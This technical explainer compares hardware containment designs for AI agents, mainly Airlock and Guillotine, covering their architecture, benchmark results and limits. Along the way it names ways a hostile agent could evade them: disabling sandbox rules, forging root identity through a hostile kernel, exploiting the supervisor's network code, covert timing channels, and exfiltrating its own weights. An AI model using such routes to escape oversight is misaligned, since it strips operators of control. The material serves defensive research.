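1. The agent's program asks its kernel for the file. OpenShell's restrictions inside the sandbox may block the request here, but Airlock doesn't rely on them, since the agent may have disabled them.
2. If the kernel doesn't already have the contents in memory, it writes a request into the shared region and calls the RMM. The RMM interrupts the supervisor's machine without involving the host.
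3. A policy engine on the supervisor's machine checks the path against every list of rules that applies to the user making the request. It refuses users who have no list.
4. If the rules allow the request, a file server opens the file. It serves only the directory set aside for the agent, and does not follow links that lead out of it.
5. The file server puts the contents in the shared region, and the RMM interrupts the agent's machine. The supervisor's machine also records the decision in its ledger.

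The policy engine depends on the agent's kernel to identify the user in step 3. The operator's file policy applies to the sandbox's user, while broader rules apply to the agent machine's root account. A hostile kernel could presumably label the agent's requests as root's, so that only the broader rules apply to them. The operator should therefore keep any file that the agent must never read out of the shared directory.

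#### A network request

If the agent requests a list of bug reports from GitHub, the supervisor performs the same checks and key substitution as in the earlier OpenShell example. In Airlock, the broker on the agent's machine forwards the request through the shared region. After the ledger has recorded the request, the supervisor's machine opens the connection through its own network card.

If the agent takes over the broker or the kernel, it can forge requests, but the supervisor still checks each one. The agent can't bypass the supervisor because the agent's machine has no network card. It also can't open a connection to the supervisor's machine, which opens all connections between the two machines itself and accepts none from the agent's.

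### Measurements on a development board

A Radxa Rock 5B+ development board running *OpenCCA* (2025), a research platform, stood in for real Arm CCA hardware. Its timings only approximate those of real hardware.

Sending a signal from one virtual machine to the other and getting a reply took a median of 9.9 microseconds, compared with 38.5 when the host passed the signals on. For 64-byte messages, a round trip between programs in the two machines was 12% faster than between two programs in the same machine. For large transfers, throughput was 51–70% lower than within one machine. The slowest result, 4.1 gigabits a second, still exceeded the capacity of the board's 2.5-gigabit network port, but the loss could matter more on a server with a faster connection.

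The cost of using files depended on how a program used them:

| Access pattern | Change with Airlock |
|---|---|
| Reading data already in the agent's memory | Within 1% |
| Writing to memory, for the kernel to save later | No measurable difference |
| Reading directly from disk | Throughput 3–6% lower |
| Writing 1 MB blocks directly to disk | Throughput 10% lower |
| Writing 4 KB blocks directly to disk | Throughput 13% lower, median delay 14% longer |
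| Writing 4 KB blocks and waiting until each is safely on disk | Throughput 35% lower, median delay 2.5 times as long |

The paper's summary puts the loss of file performance below 15%, but that figure leaves out the last row. Databases often write this way to avoid losing transactions in a crash.

These tests also didn't include protection for stored data, which Arm CCA doesn't provide. The researchers separately tried a system that encrypts the disk and detects if someone has replaced its contents with an older version. With this system, the speed of reading large blocks fell from 112 to 14 megabytes a second, even without Airlock, because the board has no encryption hardware.

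Agents spend much of their time waiting for the model, so they slowed down less than some of these figures suggest. The researchers used the same 12 tasks as in their test of the ledger, with the model on OpenAI's servers. Without the ledger, average task time rose by 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Time spent on the agent's own machine rose by 33%, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds. Adding the ledger brought the total increase in task time to 11%.

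The tasks that used the disk most finished 4% faster with Airlock, but only because the agent happened to take fewer steps. Differences of a few percent in total time may therefore be due to chance. The baseline's single virtual machine also had all three processors, whereas Airlock reserved one for the supervisor, which may account for some of the slowdown. The researchers didn't check whether the agents' answers were correct.

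### Why neither design replaces the other

| | Guillotine | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| What it confines | The model and the software that runs it | The agent's program, tools and helper agents |
| What the operator must trust | The new chips, hypervisor, misbehaviour detector and physical safeguards; the administrators in part | The processor, its firmware and everything in the supervisor's virtual machine |
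| What it assumes may be hostile | The model | The agent, its kernel and the host |
| Inspection | The hypervisor can read a paused core's registers and memory | The supervisor receives file and network requests but can't read the agent's private memory |
| What it leaves out | How to define and recognise misbehaviour | Denial of service, misuse of permitted services, physical attacks |
| Evidence | None yet | A prototype on an emulated platform |

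In the package installation described earlier, Guillotine's hypervisor could inspect the model while the model wrote `pip install pandas`, but the installation script would have to run elsewhere because model cores can't run new executable code. Coding agents constantly need to run programs that have just been downloaded or compiled. Airlock would check the script's file requests and connections, but those checks wouldn't reveal why the model was installing the package.

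Guillotine and Airlock also protect against different kinds of theft. A model's weights are normally on the inference server, so Airlock can't stop a model from attacking that server and sending its own weights out. If a malicious package takes over the agent's kernel, Airlock can still protect the access keys on the supervisor's machine, which Guillotine was not designed to do.

An operator could use both Guillotine and Airlock and still miss harm done through permitted actions. Edera, a company that sells hypervisors, makes this objection in *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads*. A model that writes convincing emails can influence people without escaping containment. Airlock's guarantees exclude the misuse of permitted services.

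#### Restoring inspection to Airlock

An operator who wants to examine the agent's memory can't do it from Airlock's host. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the inspection software in the RMM, which can already read a confidential machine's memory. The system pauses the machine, uses a processor register to find the kernel's data, and sends encrypted results to the machine's owner. It can schedule its own checks, so a hostile host can't warn an intruder to restore normal-looking data beforehand.

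RealmEye detected a real malicious program on Arm's simulator that hid processes and altered the kernel's table of system calls. An operator could in principle combine RealmEye with Airlock, but that would add code to the firmware that keeps Airlock's two machines apart, so a bug in the inspection software could weaken the isolation.

### Cost and GPU performance

Guillotine's cost is hard to estimate because nobody has built it. An operator would need new processors, a formally verified hypervisor, tamper-resistant enclosures and regular inspections. *Governed MCP* (2026), which presents a checker for agents' tool calls, describes Guillotine as a design for existing processors, but Mickens and colleagues explicitly say it needs special hardware.

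GPUs may be the largest problem. Edera objects that sending all communication with devices through the hypervisor's cores could create a bottleneck, and that the paper doesn't address this. Suppose a model takes 20 milliseconds and 500 GPU commands to produce a token, and checking each command adds 10 microseconds. If none of the checking overlaps with the GPU's work, each token takes 5 milliseconds longer, a 25% slowdown. Sending commands in batches would help, but the hypervisor would still need to understand what was in each batch, and a command to multiply two tables of numbers looks much the same whatever the model is planning.

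Airlock avoids the problem in its tests by keeping the model on a remote server. An agent that trains models would need its own GPU. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, notes that Arm CCA doesn't by itself protect the memory of a separate GPU. The operator would have to combine Arm CCA with a GPU that has its own protection.

### Trust in the misbehaviour detector

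Guillotine's separate cores and memory work whether or not anyone detects misbehaviour, but its response to a dangerous model depends heavily on the detector, which the paper treats as a black box inside the trusted computing base. Mickens and colleagues suggest several methods, including filters on the model's inputs and outputs and techniques that alter its internal activity, and say the best one depends on the model. Edera argues that this undermines the aim of a general containment system, since each new kind of model might need a different detector.

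If the detector misses a harmful plan, the model stays at level 1 and can use its ports freely. A false alarm could take an important service offline. Formal verification of the hypervisor doesn't reduce either risk, because it can prove that the hypervisor carries out the detector's verdict correctly but not that the verdict is right.

Airlock needs no such judgement to enforce its rules about files and destinations, but someone has to write good rules in advance. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents a test environment for regulators, also called KNOX, that automates part of this work. It runs on Intel's confidential virtual machines and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Before an agent starts work, a planning model turns the user's request into a list of expected tool calls, and KNOX derives a policy from that list. A monitor then blocks any action outside the policy, such as sending an email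 because of a hidden instruction on a web page. Duddu and colleagues report that producing signed evidence adds less than 1% overhead.

KNOX assumes that the attacker can manipulate only outside material, and that the planner is a standard model from a trusted source. If the planner were hostile, it could include the harmful action in its plan.

### Dependence on firmware

Airlock's guarantees fail if someone can exploit the RMM or the supervisor's machine. *More Granular, Less Trust* (2026) puts the RMM at 33,000 lines of code, the more privileged monitor beneath it at 500,000, and the operating system in a confidential virtual machine at at least 26 million. Airlock adds only 629 lines to the RMM, but its supervisor runs on a full Linux kernel. By Anderson's standard, this is far too much code to verify completely.

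The agent's machine can reach only a small part of that code directly, but one exposed part is in the supervisor's kernel. Airlock by default has this kernel process the network data that the agent's machine places in shared memory, because doing so is faster. A flaw in the code that processes this data could let a hostile agent take over the kernel and therefore the supervisor. Airlock can instead process the data in an ordinary program, which was slower in the researchers' tests but would give an attacker less power.

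The host and a hostile agent can also still communicate in some ways. The agent's machine still uses the host for a few device settings, and could hide information in their values or timing. On processors with the board's type of interrupt controller, the host can also tell when one machine signals the other, but not why. Arm's next design should prevent the host from detecting these signals.

An operator can't simply install Airlock on other confidential computing systems. The researchers think Intel could support it by changing the signed module that manages its protected machines, and expect AMD's design to be harder to adapt. They name NVIDIA's Vera and Microsoft's Cobalt processors as future platforms.

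They also suggest moving the supervisor's work to a DPU, which would bring Airlock closer to Guillotine's separation of hardware. NVIDIA already sells something similar. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026), models run on the company's Rubin systems, agents run on Vera processors, and the Sentry security software runs on a BlueField-4 DPU. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* explains that NVIDIA intends Sentry to keep working even if an agent takes over the host, but it remains unclear whether Sentry can reliably recognise misbehaviour. The operator would also depend on NVIDIA for both the machines that run the agents and the card that controls them.
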